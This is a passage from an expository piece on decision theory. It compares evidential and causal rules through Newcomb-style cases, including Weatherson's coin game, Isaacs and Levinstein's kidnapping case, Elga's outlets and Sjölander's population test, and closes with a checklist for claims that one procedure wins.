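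Arntzenius tried to use the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt against Jeffrey's rule with the bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which the rule's followers seem to lose 70 cents a game. Wells agrees with Ahmed and Price that this argument fails. Jeffrey's rule recommends the Red Sox only after the agent hears whether she will win, and among people who have heard the same news, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Letting the agent pay to silence the predictor doesn't save the argument, because a self-aware follower of Lewis's rule would also pay. Once such a follower hears that she will lose, becoming more confident that she will bet on the Yankees makes her more confident that they will lose, so Lewis's rule can't consistently recommend betting on them.

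### Winning a game by giving nothing away

Weatherson's own case avoids Ahmed's complaint, because the players he compares have the same beliefs when they make different choices. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the player but not to a demon. The player announces "up" or "down", and the demon guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would announce on heads and on tails, and it uses this prediction to interpret the announcement. If the announcement tells it nothing or surprises it, it guesses at random. The player receives:

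| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, up is better whatever the demon guesses, so every player announces up and the demon expects it. On tails, the expected payoffs depend on the demon's prediction:

| Announcement on tails | Demon expected up | Demon expected down |
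|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If the demon expected up on both heads and tails, it guesses at random, so up is worth (40 + 28)/2 = 34 and down is worth (0 + 44)/2 = 22. If it expected down on tails, it takes "up" as a sign of heads and "down" as a sign of tails, so up is worth 40 and down is worth 44.

By Jeffrey's rule, the player should expect 34 from up and 44 from down, so she announces down on tails. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Under Gallow's theory she should announce up, because up is better by 12 if the demon expected up, while down is better by only 4 if it expected down. Someone who always announces up gives the demon no information and averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

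Some other causal theories do worse. Under Lewis's own formula, the player should announce up on tails only if her credence that the demon expected it is above 0.25. Weatherson reads Arntzenius's theory as recommending down, as Jeffrey's rule does.

On tails, the follower of Jeffrey's rule does better than the other player, by 44 to 34. She does worse overall because of heads, where she gets 40 and the other player averages 220, even though both make the same announcement. She could reply that the demon gave the other player better chances, but that is the same excuse two-boxers give.

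Weatherson claims only that evidentialists can't consistently use the argument from riches. He doesn't claim that the game refutes Jeffrey's rule or vindicates Gallow's theory, which does worse in Newcomb's problem. If we replace the 400 with *x*, the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + *x*)/4, which is higher than 42 only if *x* is above 60. But the two players disagree only about what to do on tails, and *x* can't be paid on tails, so neither of them considers it when making that choice. The averages show which rule would have been best to adopt before the game, and neither rule is meant to answer that question.

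An updateless agent does ask this question. If she values policies evidentially, her plan for tails will be to announce up if *x* is above 60 and down if *x* is below 60. Weatherson leaves open whether theories like functional decision theory can use the argument from riches, although he thinks there are other good objections to those theories.

### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Ahmed's reply to Wells but still reject Jeffrey's rule. They agree with Lewis that the rule recommends managing the news, and they support this with their own case, which has no predictor. They think Newcomb's problem doesn't show that the rule does this, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, for a different reason.

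John's kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds before he learns the result. After tails, the light has a 90% chance of being red and is otherwise green. After heads, it has a 90% chance of being green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

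If he doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him should be 0.9. If he pays, red is weaker evidence of tails, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself. For someone who pays, the chances of a red light are:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Coin landed tails | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Coin landed heads | 0.1 | 0.19 |

After heads, for example, the light in the second round is red with probability 0.19, which is the sum of 0.1 (the first was red) and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 (the first was green and the second is red by chance). If John thought the two rounds equally likely before seeing the light, his credence in torture given that he pays is (0.9 + 0.99)/(0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19), or about 0.867. This is 0.033 lower than his credence in torture given that he doesn't pay. Paying costs him at most $2, so by Jeffrey's rule he should pay if avoiding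 torture is worth more than about $60 to him. Under Lewis's rule and functional decision theory, he should keep his money, because his choice has no influence on the coin.

The kidnappers torture half of the payers and half of the non-payers, and the payers also lose money. Not paying therefore has the better average return, and everyone can see that, so Isaacs and Levinstein use Ahmed and Price's four-line argument against Jeffrey's rule. They compare John to someone with migraines who has paid to receive false warnings of attacks so that each warning is less worrying.

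Evidentialists could answer in several ways. Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but say that the rule's advice to John is a flaw whatever we call it. They also admit that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change the advice, but they reject that requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

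Another answer is to dispute the credences. Some philosophers think that John's uncertainty about which round he is in shouldn't affect his beliefs about the coin. On their view, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and his credence in torture is about 0.84 whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein respond by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never sees the same light twice. Then, on this view too, the figures are 0.867 and 0.9.

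An evidentialist can still insist on comparing people who have the same information. Torture follows 86.7% of the red lights that payers see, compared with 90% of those that non-payers see. But payers lower the percentage only by making themselves see more red lights. In Newcomb's problem, the people who do better in the same kind of comparison are at least richer. An updateless agent would keep her money even if she valued policies evidentially, because before she sees any light the chance of torture is 0.5 under both policies.

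Isaacs and Levinstein say that the best argument against a sensible theory makes its idea of the best choice look foolish. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) shows how easy it is to do this to either side. Professor Causey works in a building where the electrical outlets scan people's brains. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them whether or not they do, and the shock is slightly worse if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it gives no shock, and it plays a nice melody if they touch it anyway. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet and always gets a shock, while children and cats walk past unharmed.

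His colleague Evidentia gives a visitor a painful shock because of a machine that scanned their brains a week earlier. If it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't shock the visitor today, it gave the visitor 20 shocks last week. The visitor remembers what happened last week, but Evidentia covers her ears so she can't hear about it. Elga says the two situations are essentially the same, although both professors seem irrational at first. He concludes that defenders of either theory also need to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

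### What a population would earn

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, replaces intuitions with a formal test. Imagine a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision rule, for example through education. The rule's score is the average utility that people would then have. In Newcomb's problem this is:

score = 1,000 × P(both boxes) + 1,000,000 × (1 − P(two-box prediction))

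Both probabilities are the ones that would hold if everyone followed the rule. Under Lewis's rule, everyone takes both boxes. Under Jeffrey's, everyone takes one. If *q*(L) and *q*(J) are the chances of a two-box prediction under the two rules, then:

score of Lewis's rule = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*(L))

score of Jeffrey's rule = 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*(J))

Lewis's rule therefore has the higher score if and only if imposing it instead of Jeffrey's rule would raise the chance of a two-box prediction by less than 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. This increase is *q*(L) − *q*(J). If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, and teaching people a rule changes none of these, the increase is zero and Lewis's rule scores $1,000 higher. If the predictor can detect how people reason, and the increase is 0.98, Jeffrey's rule scores $979,000 higher.

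Sjölander assumes that people have accurate beliefs about whatever their rule asks them to consider, so followers of Jeffrey's rule know how much one-boxers and two-boxers earn on average, and followers of Lewis's rule know how much people would earn if someone made them take one box or both. He admits a "touch of circularity" for Jeffrey's rule, because beliefs about what one-boxers earn help determine who takes one box. He answers that the beliefs come first and cause the choices. Another difficulty arises if everyone follows Jeffrey's rule and takes one box, because there are then no two-boxers whose earnings the beliefs could match.

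He also assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for Jeffrey's rule to recommend one box. The chance of a two-box prediction must therefore be more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers, which is equivalent to Lewis's average of 0.5005. This gap is a correlation among people as they are, so it differs from *q*(L) − *q*(J), which is the effect of changing their rule. For example, a predictor who sorted people into fixed groups, like Neal's, could be right 77% of the time without responding to a change in what people are taught.

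A third assumption is that the predictor responds the same way to any two rules that lead everyone to make the same choice. Every rule that always recommends one box then gets the same score as Jeffrey's, so the test can't distinguish Jeffrey's rule from functional decision theory here. A rule that chooses at random might score higher. If the predictor expected two-boxing only from people who were more likely than not to take both boxes, the best rule would be to take both just under half the time, which would add nearly $500 to the million on average.

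In other problems, a rule affects people's welfare only through the acts it recommends. The smoking lesion is an example, because teaching people a decision rule doesn't change who has the lesion. Sjölander proves that Lewis's rule never scores lower than Jeffrey's in such problems if people's beliefs are accurate.

This test measures the benefit of adopting a rule, not of acting on it after the predictor has filled the boxes. If teaching Jeffrey's rule would change enough predictions, the policy-maker should teach it, even by Lewis's own rule, because she is choosing between policies by their effects. But once a student faces the boxes, teaching can no longer change the prediction, and taking both still adds $1,000. A low score doesn't refute an evidentialist either, because she claims only that her choice is evidence of the prediction, not that learning her rule influenced it.

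### Checking a claim that a procedure wins

When someone claims that one procedure does better than another, it helps to ask:

1. What varies? It may be a single act, a policy for responding to evidence, or the rule that a whole population follows. A policy can be worth adopting even if one of the acts it requires is costly when the time comes.
2. What stays fixed? In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers win if the contents of the box stay fixed, and one-boxers win if only the agent's information does.
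3. When does the agent choose? Check whether she chooses before or after the prediction, and before or after she sees any evidence. If she chooses more than once, ask what she expects herself to do later.
4. Who is in the comparison? Check whether they had the same options, beliefs and chances of a good outcome, and whether the average counts each person once or counts every occasion on which someone sees a certain piece of evidence.
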